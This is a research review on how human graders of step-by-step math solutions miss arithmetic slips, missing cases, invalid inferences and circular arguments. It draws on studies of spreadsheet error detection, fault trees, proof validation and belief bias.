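### Planted errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheet experiments provide detection rates for several kinds of error in the same material. For *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a spreadsheet of payroll, office expenses and projected costs. They asked 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students to correct every error they found. They adapted the spreadsheet from Howe and Simkin's (2006) experiment with 228 students, and they also report the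 detection rates from that experiment.

| Kind of error | Planted by Bishop and McDaid | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students | Detected by Howe and Simkin's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry, such as a negative value or a number entered as text | 8 | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Formula, such as a wrong range of cells | 26 | 79% | 63% | 54% |
| Breach of a company rule, such as overtime pay for an ineligible employee | 4 | 85% | 65% | 60% |
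| Clerical, such as a spelling mistake | 4 | 17% | 11% | 66% |

Data entry errors, probably the closest match to arithmetic slips and sign errors, were not consistently easier to find than formula errors. Howe and Simkin's students did better on data entry, the professionals did better on formulas, and Bishop and McDaid's students did equally well on both.

The rates for clerical errors differ most between the two experiments. Howe and Simkin had told their students that the spreadsheet might contain clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid's participants showed little interest in such errors, and most of the professionals thought them irrelevant. Telling people which kinds of error to look for may therefore make a large difference, although the two spreadsheets contained different numbers of clerical errors.

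Bishop and McDaid do not give a separate rate for sign errors, which would fall under their data entry or formula categories. Neither do Landy and Goldstone or Kirshner and Awtry, so these results don't show whether people miss sign errors more often than arithmetic slips.

One formula in the spreadsheet compared a total with a limit of 7,000, but a note on the spreadsheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected the error, compared with 58% of the students, though with so few professionals the difference could easily be chance. Nearly all the professionals checked the cell exactly twice. Those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds there on the first visit, and the others spent only slightly less. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic easily and so did not examine it closely enough to notice the wrong number.

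Participants could choose which cells to open, whereas a step grader has to label every line presented. Participants who inspected more cells corrected more errors (R² = 0.64), which suggests that they missed some errors because they never looked at the cells. However, Bishop and McDaid counted any edited cell as inspected, so part of this correlation comes from how they measured inspection.

Participants also had to repair the errors, and a correction rate can be much lower than a detection rate. Another formula referred to the wrong cell on a different worksheet. Of the professionals, 38% corrected it and 46% noticed the error but repaired it wrongly, so about 85% detected it.

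The rates also depend on which errors the researchers planted. Teo and Lee-Partridge (2001), in *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection*, found that detection seems to depend on the error's prominence, its type, and the reader's practice. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) criticizes earlier experiments for planting errors without good evidence of how common and visible each kind is. Different data entry errors might have produced a rate well above or below 63%.

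Bishop and McDaid also calculated what share of the errors groups of three students would have corrected if their corrections were combined. The average was 81%, compared with 58% for a single student. If all errors were equally hard and the students missed them independently, the group average would be about 93%. The lower result suggests that students tended to miss the same errors.

### Whether calculators and code prevent these misses

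Excel did all the arithmetic in these spreadsheets, and people still left many errors uncorrected. A calculator or program can check whether 7 × 18 is 116, but checking whether 18 was the right number to use requires comparing the line with the problem or an earlier result.

The 30 annotators for *MathDebugger* were graduate students in science and engineering, and Liang and colleagues allowed them to use calculators and reference materials. The annotators first solved each problem themselves, then labeled the earliest error and explained it in writing. Two reviewers independently checked every label, and the researchers discarded the work of any annotator whose accuracy fell below 90%. The effort took two months and cost about $50,000.

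These measures make it more likely that someone will redo a doubtful calculation, but Liang and colleagues did not compare annotators with and without calculators. Even with these aids, agreement on computational errors fell from a kappa of 0.91 on the simpler problems to 0.70 on the harder ones.

A reference solution can also help graders find a slip. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024), teachers marked the first wrong step in about 1,000 solutions to grade-school problems, with a reference solution available. If both solutions use the same method, the teacher can look for the slip at the first number that differs. The comparison helps less when the methods differ, because the intermediate numbers may then differ without being wrong.

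Graders should also accept fewer wrong calculations on trust under OpenAI's pencil-and-paper rule for PRM800K, which requires them to reject a difficult calculation instead of working through it.

Automatic checking would probably catch more slips than giving graders an optional calculator, because a grader is unlikely to recalculate a line that looks right. Before a person sees a solution, a program could evaluate every numerical equation in it, and algebra software could detect that −2(x − 3) does not equal −2x − 6. This should work well for steps written as explicit calculations, provided the software reads the notation correctly. It would not catch a number copied wrongly from the problem, because if a solution used 7,000 in place of 70,000 from the start, every later calculation could still be correct.

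## Missing and mishandled cases

A grader can compare a miscopied number with the problem, but a missing case does not appear on the page.

Mathematicians split an argument into cases when no single line of reasoning covers every possibility. The textbook chapter *Section 5.2 Proofs with cases* illustrates this with the claim that n² + 5n − 7 is odd for every whole number n. If n is even, then n² and 5n are both even. If n is odd, then n² and 5n are both odd. Their sum is even in either case, so subtracting 7 gives an odd number. These two cases prove the claim because every whole number is even or odd.

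An argument by cases can fail because it leaves out a possibility (a missing case) or because the reasoning inside a case is wrong (a mishandled case). *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), which sorts the failures of AI-written proofs, calls a bad split into cases "wrong division". Its example divides functions into those that are always positive, always zero and always negative, which leaves out every function that changes sign. The category also includes overlapping cases. Overlap is usually harmless in a proof, where it only means proving something twice, but it can make the total too high in a counting problem.

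### Two ways to lose a solution

Suppose someone solves x² = 5x by dividing both sides by x and answers x = 5. Dividing by x is valid only if x is not 0, so this method misses the solution x = 0. Substitution exposes many sign errors, but it doesn't expose this omission. Both sides equal 25 when x = 5, which confirms that 5 is a solution but not that it is the only one.

Inequalities lose solutions in a similar way. To solve

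6/(x − 2) < 3

one would like to multiply both sides by x − 2, but the direction of the inequality depends on whether x − 2 is positive or negative. If x > 2, multiplying gives 6 < 3(x − 2), so x > 4. If x < 2, the inequality reverses to 6 > 3(x − 2), which gives x < 4, and every number below 2 satisfies that. The full answer is therefore x < 2 or x > 4.

Suppose a solution handles x > 2 correctly. It can still go wrong over x < 2 in several ways.

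| What the solution does about x < 2 | Its final answer | What a grader can find |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions it | x > 4 | No false line before the final answer |
| Forgets to reverse the inequality, gets x > 4, and concludes that this case has no solutions | x > 4 | A false line, 6 < 3(x − 2) |
| Reverses the inequality but forgets that x must be below 2 | Every number except 4 | A wrong value in the answer: x = 3 gives 6 < 3 |

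The first two solutions end with the same wrong answer, but only the one that mishandles the case contains a false line before that answer. Every number in the answer is a solution, so a grader checking by substitution would find the error only by trying a number the answer excludes, such as x = 0.

Lists of error types don't always group these mistakes together. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) has separate categories for missing edge cases and incorrect inequality directions, and a solution that multiplies an inequality by x − 2 without addressing its sign could fit either. *AdvancedMathBench* puts omitted cases, boundary conditions and derivations under "incomplete argument", and keeps false statements and miscalculations separate. Both lists describe errors that models make, and neither gives the share that human graders miss.

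### Why omissions are harder to find and label

A grader can check a line by asking whether it follows from what came before, but finding a missing case requires thinking of a possibility that the solution never mentions. This is easy when the wording suggests the other case, as when a proof begins "if n is even" and the reader thinks of odd n. It is harder when a geometric proof uses a perpendicular that happens to land inside a triangle, because nothing in the text suggests a triangle in which it lands outside.

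When a solution divides by x without mentioning separate cases, the division is a sign that the case x = 0 may be missing. Multiplying an inequality by an expression of unknown sign is a similar sign, as is taking a square root of both sides, since x² = 9 has the solutions 3 and −3. Graders can learn to stop at these operations and check what they exclude. It is probably much harder to train graders to catch omissions that depend on the details of one problem.

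A grader who does notice a missing case still has to decide which step to mark as wrong. Consider this short solution to the inequality:

1. If x > 2, then 6 < 3(x − 2).
2. So x > 4.
3. The solutions are all x > 4.

Lines 1 and 2 are correct, so under OpenAI's rule for PRM800K, line 3 would get the negative label, as in OpenAI's example of a lost solution. This works well enough when the last line is false.

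The last line of a proof is often the theorem itself. If someone proves that n² + 5n − 7 is odd for even n and forgets about odd n, the conclusion that it is odd for every n is still true. The grader must mark this true statement incorrect because the earlier steps don't prove it. A grader who interprets "incorrect" as "false" may notice the gap and still pass every step.

Two graders can also notice the same omission but mark different lines. One may mark the line that introduces the incomplete case split, while the other marks the line that draws a general conclusion from it. If a study counts only exact matches with a reference label, at least one of them will appear to have missed the error.

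### The fault-tree experiment

The best-known evidence that people overlook omissions comes from an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). It studied how people judge a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The tree in the experiment showed why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a later paper by the same researchers, also describes the experiment and its results.

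The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. One group of college students saw this version, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. All three groups imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many delays each category had caused. The instructions mentioned that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

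Students who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "all other problems". For example, students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. For students whose tree lacked those three branches, "other" should have been 46.8%, but it was only 14.0%.

| Raters and removed branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if raters had fully allowed for the omission | "Other" in the pruned tree |
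|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. When the tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. The full tree had 93 raters and the pruned trees had 29 and 26, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the shortfalls are large. A second study replicated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

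Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the mechanics did somewhat better than that suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same pruned tree. This difference is tentative because only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the pruned one. It fits the abstract of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study in which people with more knowledge of the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

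This task differs from checking a proof because the students estimated proportions. Nobody asked them to find a missing branch or decide whether the tree was complete. They may have started by spreading the 100 failures fairly evenly over the categories they were shown and then adjusted too little. That would produce much the same result even if they could easily have named the missing causes.

Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three other explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that causes absent from the diagram don't come to mind, and it would be the most relevant to grading. Credibility could matter too, if graders trust a confident solution to have listed all the cases. Ambiguity about what a category covers seems less relevant, since a case like "x < 2" has a precise meaning.

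The possible causes of car trouble are also open-ended, whereas a grader can often prove that a list of mathematical cases is complete. But the students had a category for whatever the tree left out and instructions that hinted at its use, and step graders usually have neither. The experiment makes it plausible that graders overlook missing cases, but its percentages are not estimates of how often they do.

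### Human detection of missing cases in proofs

No published study appears to measure how often people notice a missing case in a mathematical solution, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The closest result from experiments on proof reading is that about 85% of Sommerhoff and Ufer's university students rejected a proof by examples, which leaves out nearly every case. However, students learn early that examples don't prove a general claim, so they can reject such a proof on sight, without thinking of a number it fails to cover. They have no such cue when a proof handles nine cases carefully and omits a tenth.

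Studies of AI-written proofs involve human experts but don't show which types of error they miss. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* used a language model to sort errors into types such as wrong division. To check the model's reliability, people gave each whole proof only a pass or fail, so their verdicts can't be broken down by type of error.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) compared the comments of human experts and language models on university-level proofs. One proof used a construction that failed completely when q < p. The paper also found that a model acting as a grader could point out a fatal algebraic error or a missing assumption and still award generous partial credit. A study that looks only at scores would record this as a miss, even though the model had detected the problem. The comments show that experts can find serious gaps, but not how many they overlook.

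*APE-Bench* (2025) describes a case in which a grader missed an omission by checking pieces separately. The task was to make three changes to a library of formal mathematics. The submitted file broke off partway through the third change and was missing 15 existing lemmas. A language model accepted the file in all three of its evaluations because the parts it examined were correct, while a human expert rejected it. This is only one case, and the grader that failed was not human. The omission was also much easier to detect than a missing case in ordinary prose, because the file had a syntax error. Still, a step grader who considers only whether each line is correct is also checking pieces separately.

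### When a case may be left out

Graders who search hard for missing cases can also flag cases that the solution doesn't need. If the problem says that x is positive, dividing x² = 5x by x loses no solutions. In the inequality above, x = 2 doesn't need a separate case because 6/(x − 2) is undefined there. A proof may also cover several cases with one general argument.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Three runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,395 proofs. An AI judge compared each one with the proof in Thomas Heath's English translation, and another automated check looked for geometric contradictions. The two checks together flagged 29 proofs as faulty. Two of the study's authors, both with mathematical training, reviewed the flagged proofs, confirming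 26 of the errors and overturning three.

All three overturned reports concerned Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. In modern terms, Proposition 9.9 is about sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, where each number is the same multiple of the one before. If the number after 1 is a square, so are all the later numbers. Heath's proof also shows the same for cubes, as in 1, 8, 64, 512. The AI proofs covered only squares, and the judge treated the cubes as a missing case. According to Li and colleagues, the statements the model had to prove mentioned only squares, so the proofs were complete.

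Whether a proof is missing a case depends on the exact wording of the statement. Some editions of Euclid include the cubes in the propositions themselves, and a proof of those versions would need to cover them. A grader should therefore work out the required cases from the problem as given, not from a reference solution, which may prove more than the problem asks. A reference solution can still suggest a possibility the grader hadn't considered.

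The judge's three mistakes amount to about 10% of the proofs it flagged, but its false alarm rate would be only 0.2% (three of 1,369 correct proofs) if all the proofs it passed were sound. Its miss rate is unknown because, beyond the flagged proofs, the experts reviewed only a random sample of 18, all of which took a different route from Heath's. They found no errors in these, though they considered four borderline on whether the route was really different. Li and colleagues also don't report how many of the 26 confirmed errors were missing cases.

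The judge's instructions required it to check, before examining individual inferences, whether the proof covered every required case, either separately or through a general argument. A similar question about the whole solution would give human step graders a place to record a missing case without having to choose a line for it. It would also prompt them to list the possible cases, which they might not do if they only judged individual lines.

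## Invalid inferences

A solution can cover every case and contain only true statements, and still be wrong because one statement does not follow from the ones before it. An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever the statements it relies on are true. Otherwise it is invalid, even if its conclusion is true. An inference may rely on earlier lines, the terms of the problem, or established results that the solution is allowed to use.

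For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 16/65 into 1/5. A grader who checks the first result with a calculator will miss the error because it is in the method.

### What a reader has to do at each step

Consider this line from a proof that √n grows without limit as n increases:

√n < √(n + 1) for every n, so √n grows without limit.

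To judge the word "so", a reader has to notice that it depends on an unstated rule, work out what the rule is, and decide whether it is true. The most natural rule here is that a sequence grows without limit if every term is larger than the last. This is false, because every term in the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... is larger than the last, but none reaches 1. The inference is therefore invalid, even though √n does grow without limit.

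A reader can miss the error at any of these points. One who never looks for the rule connecting the two statements will see that both are true and move on. Another may repair the step without noticing, by supplying a better reason than the solution does, for instance that √n exceeds 100 once n exceeds 10,000, and likewise for any other number. A third may identify the rule correctly but accept it because they can't think of an increasing sequence with a limit.

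This account of checking comes from Weber and Alcock, and Weber (2008) summarizes it in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* They add that the warrant must be acceptable to the community the proof is written for, so a true warrant may still need its own proof if the readers haven't yet established it.

### How students judged invalid inferences

The line about √n comes from an experiment in *Proof validation in real analysis* (Alcock and Weber, 2005), in which 13 undergraduate mathematics majors read the flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two did so for a sound mathematical reason. If only those two count as having detected the error, the detection rate was 15%. The group was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 2% to 45%.

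In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed all eight undergraduates in an introductory proofs course. The students judged four purported proofs that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Earlier students had written all four for a take-home test. Each student gave a verdict at the start and end of two readings, and could answer "unsure" every time except the last.

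| Purported proof | Right at first | Unsure at first | Wrong at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats odd and even n² separately, but establishes neither case | 4 of 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 of 8 |
| Sound proof | 5 of 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| Goes from n × n = 3x straight to "3 divides n" | 4 of 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Proves the converse | 2 of 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 of 8 |

The converse of a statement swaps its condition and its conclusion. Every multiple of 4 is even, but the converse, that every even number is a multiple of 4, is false. The last purported proof in the table starts from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3, which justifies only n² = 3m, but the next step is n = 3m. The following line correctly squares 3m to get 3(3m²), so apart from a confused last line, the argument shows the converse, that n² is a multiple of 3 whenever n is.

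Only a quarter of the students rejected this argument at first, and half accepted it. One who accepted it wrote that it was "the easiest for me to understand". The algebra is easy to follow, and the invalid inference is one short line near the beginning.

By the end, seven of the eight students rejected it, but only two correctly said that it proved the converse. These two were also the only students who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview. Their own attempts seem to have helped them see the structure, though one also thought that the odd-and-even argument proved the converse. She may have been reading her own earlier false start into it.

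Across all four arguments, the share of the students' verdicts that were correct rose from 46% to 81%. This is weaker evidence for a second reading than it appears, because most of the gain came from students who had been unsure and eventually had to choose. On the three faulty arguments, wrong acceptances fell only from eight to six out of 24. The clearest improvement was on the converse, where wrong acceptances fell from four to one.

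The interviewer, who also taught the course, may have contributed to that improvement by asking students to explain themselves, although she never told them which arguments were proofs. One student initially accepted the converse argument. While explaining it, she noticed that it had not shown that n was a multiple of 3, and after half a minute of silence she changed her verdict. When the interviewer then asked where m had come from, she saw that the argument had started in the wrong place. Paid graders usually have nobody to ask them such questions, but a grading form could include a space for them to write down the justification for a doubtful step.

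The students mostly noticed local errors. In the odd-and-even argument, five of them commented on notation such as n² = 9n², and most spent a long time on a garbled line that did not affect whether the argument worked. One student read the argument for 15 minutes, decided that its main fault was using the same letter for two numbers, and accepted the argument after mentally renaming one of them.

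The students said they checked proofs carefully, step by step, but Selden and Selden concluded that such descriptions are a poor guide to whether students can judge a proof. Dataset builders should probably be just as cautious about graders who say they check every inference.

### Rejecting examples but accepting bad deductions

Students who accept invalid inferences don't necessarily have low standards of proof. In Weber's *Mathematics Majors' Perceptions of Conviction, Validity, and Proof* (2010), 28 mathematics majors who had completed an introductory proof course judged ten arguments. Most did not accept an argument from examples as a proof, but they often accepted invalid deductive arguments because they did not see the flaw. Similarly, the German students in Sommerhoff and Ufer's experiment rejected the proof by examples far more often than the proof with the wrong warrant.

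An invalid deduction, unlike a proof by examples, looks like a valid deduction. Both have symbols, connecting words and a conclusion, so the reader has to examine the content to tell them apart.

In a smaller study, *Validation of Mathematical Proofs*, the Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics (2009) interviewed 24 number theory students. Fourteen had taken an inquiry-based course and ten had taken another kind of course. The students rated each of ten arguments from 1 to 5, using a test that Weber had designed.

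| Average rating | Inquiry-based: valid arguments | Inquiry-based: invalid arguments | Other course: valid arguments | Other course: invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well they understood it | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| How far it convinced them | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| How well it explained the result | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The students felt they understood the invalid arguments about as well as the valid ones. Their ratings of how convinced they were distinguished the two better, especially in the inquiry-based group. Both groups recognized that a calculus argument based on appearances was not a proof, but students from the other courses more often mistook an invalid number theory deduction for a fully rigorous proof. The volunteers were good mathematics students, and average ratings don't show how often students missed an error. Still, the results suggest that graders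 shouldn't treat being able to follow a step as evidence that it is valid.

Mathematics teachers can have the same difficulty. Weber (2008) notes that Knuth interviewed 16 highly qualified high school teachers in 2002 and found that many were willing to accept flawed arguments as proofs.

### How mathematicians judged the same arguments

Weber gave Selden and Selden's four arguments to eight research mathematicians, none of whom specialized in number theory. He told them that students in an introductory proof course had written the arguments. All eight rejected the converse argument and the odd-and-even argument. Seven accepted the sound proof, and one rejected it because its opening was awkward. Six of the eight took less than ten minutes to judge all four arguments.

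Seven of the mathematicians checked an argument's structure before examining individual lines, mainly looking at what it assumed and whether those assumptions suited the method of proof. One of them rejected the converse argument as soon as he reached n = 3m, because he saw that it assumed the conclusion. A step grader who labels each line before looking at the next may skip this check, particularly if the task doesn't require the grader to state what the solution has to establish.

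The mathematicians did not examine every line at length. They also read up to four harder arguments. Across all the material, Weber counted 225 occasions when a mathematician read a statement whose validity could be judged.

| What the mathematicians did | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the statement immediately, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after reasoning from mathematical properties | 48 |
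| Accepted it after trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

In some of the 122 immediate acceptances, the mathematician may have supplied a warrant without saying it aloud. Eye-tracking experiments, which record where readers look, are another way to study this.

In two of the 19 cases in the third row, mathematicians accepted a claim after checking a single example. One harder argument included the claim that if a is even, 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. A mathematician worked out that 3² + 1 = 10, which does leave a remainder of 2, and moved on. The claim is true for every even a, but a false claim that held for a = 2 would have passed the same check. Mathematicians may know when such shortcuts are safe, and several said they relied on their understanding of the field. Graders working outside their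 own field have less reason to trust these shortcuts.

### When the missing warrant is true

The mathematicians disagreed about the argument from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n". Selden and Selden considered it invalid because filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem. Five of the mathematicians also rejected it, two accepted it, and one said its validity depended on what the student already knew.

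All eight mathematicians saw that a well-known theorem would fill the gap: if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. The inference works because 3 is prime. It would fail for 4, which divides 6 × 6 = 36 but does not divide 6. Those who hesitated were unsure whether students at that stage could use the theorem without mentioning it.

Such disagreements also occur beyond exercises for beginners. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid and found substantial disagreement.

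The miss rate for invalid inferences therefore depends partly on who writes the answer key. By Selden and Selden's verdict, two of Weber's eight mathematicians missed an error, although both knew a true warrant for the step. A labeling guide can reduce this problem by listing the results that a solution may use without proof, but it won't help a grader who doesn't notice that 4 is not prime.

### Belief bias

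The theorem was true in all these experiments, and most readers probably believed it. Research on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's validity by how believable its conclusion is, suggests that their belief could make a faulty argument harder to reject.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) produced the best-known results in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They asked students to judge syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The students had to assume that the premises were true and decide whether the conclusion followed. One syllogism of this kind is:

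- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, though it is obviously true in real life. The premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive, so every addictive thing could still be an expensive cigarette.

The table gives the share of arguments that the students accepted, averaged over three experiments.

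| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

The students missed 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. They also wrongly rejected 44% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 11% of those with believable ones.

Psychologists disagree about whether belief makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or only changes how readily they accept arguments in general. The percentages seem to support the first view. The students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 18 percentage points when the conclusions were believable and by 46 points when they were unbelievable. Evans and colleagues proposed that people accept a believable conclusion without much thought and examine the logic mainly when they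 dislike the conclusion.

The usual signal detection formulas give a similar result, with a d' of about 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. The criterion also changes, from 0.89 to −0.57. But these formulas assume that suspicion varies equally widely among valid and invalid arguments. If it varies about 1.7 times as widely among the valid ones, a change in the criterion alone can reproduce all four acceptance rates, so the rates cannot show which description is right.

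In *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs*, Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) asked people how confident they were in each verdict. Confidence ratings show how detections and false alarms would change together if the same person demanded more or less evidence. The researchers concluded that belief changes how much evidence people demand (the criterion) but not how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones (sensitivity). They argued that earlier researchers had found an effect on sensitivity by subtracting one percentage from another, which is misleading when the relation between detections and false alarms is curved.

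Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the way people use a confidence scale can itself produce such a curve, so the ratings did not rule out rival models. Dube and colleagues defended their conclusion that year. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013) then found that believability did affect sensitivity for complex syllogisms. The effect disappeared under time pressure and among people with lower cognitive ability, presumably because these participants did not examine the logic closely for either believable or unbelievable conclusions.

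Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) later reanalyzed 22 studies that had collected confidence ratings. They found no general effect of belief on sensitivity, though the effect appeared to vary between individuals. They also found no consistent sign that suspicion varies more widely for one kind of argument, so the factor of 1.7 may not explain the 1983 results. The evidence for a shift in the criterion is strong, while an additional loss of sensitivity seems to depend on the person and the task.

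Different instructions might offset a shift in step graders' criterion for accepting an inference, but not a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell valid inferences from invalid ones. To avoid that loss, graders would have to examine the logic of solutions they already believed.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Belief bias may matter for step grading because many solutions reach the right answer despite a faulty step. The argument that graders will tend to miss such steps has three premises:

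1. The grader knows or believes that the final answer is right.
2. A right answer makes the solution's conclusion believable.
3. People accept invalid arguments more often when they believe the conclusion.

It follows, if the comparison holds, that graders will miss more bad steps in solutions with right answers than in solutions with wrong ones.

The first premise is often true, since the graders for PRM800K and *ProcessBench* had the correct answers.

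The second premise is weaker. A syllogism's single inference leads directly to its conclusion, but the bad step in a long solution may come ten lines before the answer and produce an unfamiliar equation that the grader has no opinion about. The bias would then have to spread from the final answer to that earlier line. This is more plausible if the grader skims the solution after seeing where it ends, or if a reference solution contains exactly the same line but derives it validly.

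The third premise has good support, but mainly from studies of students judging short verbal arguments. Those studies also paired both valid and invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so believability was no guide to validity. In mathematics, by contrast, a right answer is evidence that the solution is sound, and graders have good reason to consider it.

How much weight a right answer deserves depends on the difficulty of the problem. *ProcessBench* found a faulty step in only 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, but in 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level ones. If a grader sees a warning sign in such a solution that is ten times as common in faulty solutions as in sound ones, the probability of a fault is, by Bayes' rule, about 27% for a grade-school problem and 91% for an Olympiad-level one. A grader who learned to trust right answers on easy problems would therefore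 trust them far too much on hard ones.

A wrong answer also gives graders a reason to keep looking for an error, so they could catch errors more often when the answer is wrong even if they had no belief bias.

No published experiment appears to have shown human step graders the same bad step both in solutions with right final answers and in solutions with wrong ones. The proof-reading experiments can't fill this gap because they used only true theorems, which correspond to the "believable" column of the syllogism table. *ProcessBench* can't fill it either, because if the experts overlooked a bad step in a solution with a right answer, that solution stayed in the collection and was counted as sound.

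Interviews with mathematicians provide some indirect evidence. One of Weber's participants said that if he was convinced a published result was true, he didn't necessarily need to read the proof. Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine other mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, and two said they did not read published proofs to check whether they were correct. One of the two said he assumed a proof was right if it was in a journal. These remarks are about deciding whether to check a proof, and they don't show that mathematicians overlook errors when asked to look. Weber's eight participants all rejected the converse argument even though its theorem was true.

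A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether the final answer affects how graders judge invalid inferences. Researchers could plant one invalid inference in a solution and write two endings, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. Only some graders would see the correct answer beforehand. Including sound solutions with the same endings would show whether the answer affected how well graders distinguish valid from invalid inferences (sensitivity) or only how readily they mark an error (criterion).

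## Circular arguments

Every inference in a circular argument can be valid, so a grader can check them all and still miss the error, which is in the argument's premises.

To test for circularity, take the conclusion and list what justifies it, then what justifies those statements, and so on. The trail can stop at anything the solution is allowed to use without proof. If it leads back to the conclusion instead, the argument is circular. This can happen in three ways:

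- The argument restates its claim in other words. "The sum of two odd numbers is even, because adding two odd numbers never gives an odd number" says the same thing twice.
- The argument openly assumes its claim. Fujita, Jones and Miyazaki (2011), in *Supporting Students to Overcome Circular Arguments in Secondary School Mathematics*, describe an Italian undergraduate who had to prove Pythagoras' theorem from a diagram. The student applied the theorem to a rectangle in the diagram, squared both sides, and obtained the theorem.
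- The argument uses another result whose own proof depends on the claim. Nothing on the page needs to repeat the claim, so the reader has to know how to prove the other result.

A proof can assume part of its own claim without being circular. Mathematical induction assumes a claim for one whole number, k, to prove it for k + 1. Each case then depends only on the one before it, back to the first case, which has its own proof. A grader who objects to the words "assume the claim holds for k" is flagging a valid step.

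### Why "A, therefore A" proves nothing

The argument "A, therefore A" is valid, because its conclusion must be true if its premise is. But it gives no reason to believe A, since anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise just as much. A logic guide from Lander University notes that if one reversed such an argument, the conclusion would prove the premise equally well.

"7 is even, therefore 7 is even" is valid even though its conclusion is false, so validity alone isn't enough for a proof. True premises aren't enough either, because if A is true, "A, therefore A" is a valid argument with a true premise, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether A is true. A proof also has to start from statements that its readers can accept without already accepting the conclusion.

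Some solutions start from the claim and work towards something obviously true. To show that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive a and b, a student might rearrange the inequality into (√a − √b)² ≥ 0. As written, this does not prove the inequality, because a false claim can also lead to a true one. Squaring both sides of −1 = 1 gives 1 = 1. But each step in the student's solution also works in reverse, so reading it from the bottom up gives a sound proof. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether to reject it, unless their instructions cover proofs written backwards.

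### The limit of sin x / x

A standard example from calculus is the claim that sin x / x tends to 1 as x tends to 0, with x in radians. A solution might run as follows:

1. By definition, the derivative of sin x at 0 is the limit of (sin x − sin 0)/(x − 0) as x tends to 0.
2. Since sin 0 = 0, this is the limit of sin x / x.
3. The derivative of sin x is cos x, so its value at 0 is cos 0 = 1.
4. Therefore sin x / x tends to 1.

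All four lines are correct. The trouble comes from the usual proof that the derivative of sin x is cos x, which starts from

[sin(x + h) − sin x]/h = sin x · (cos h − 1)/h + cos x · (sin h)/h

The right side tends to cos x as h tends to 0 only if (cos h − 1)/h tends to 0 and (sin h)/h tends to 1. The second limit is the one the solution is meant to prove, with h in place of x.

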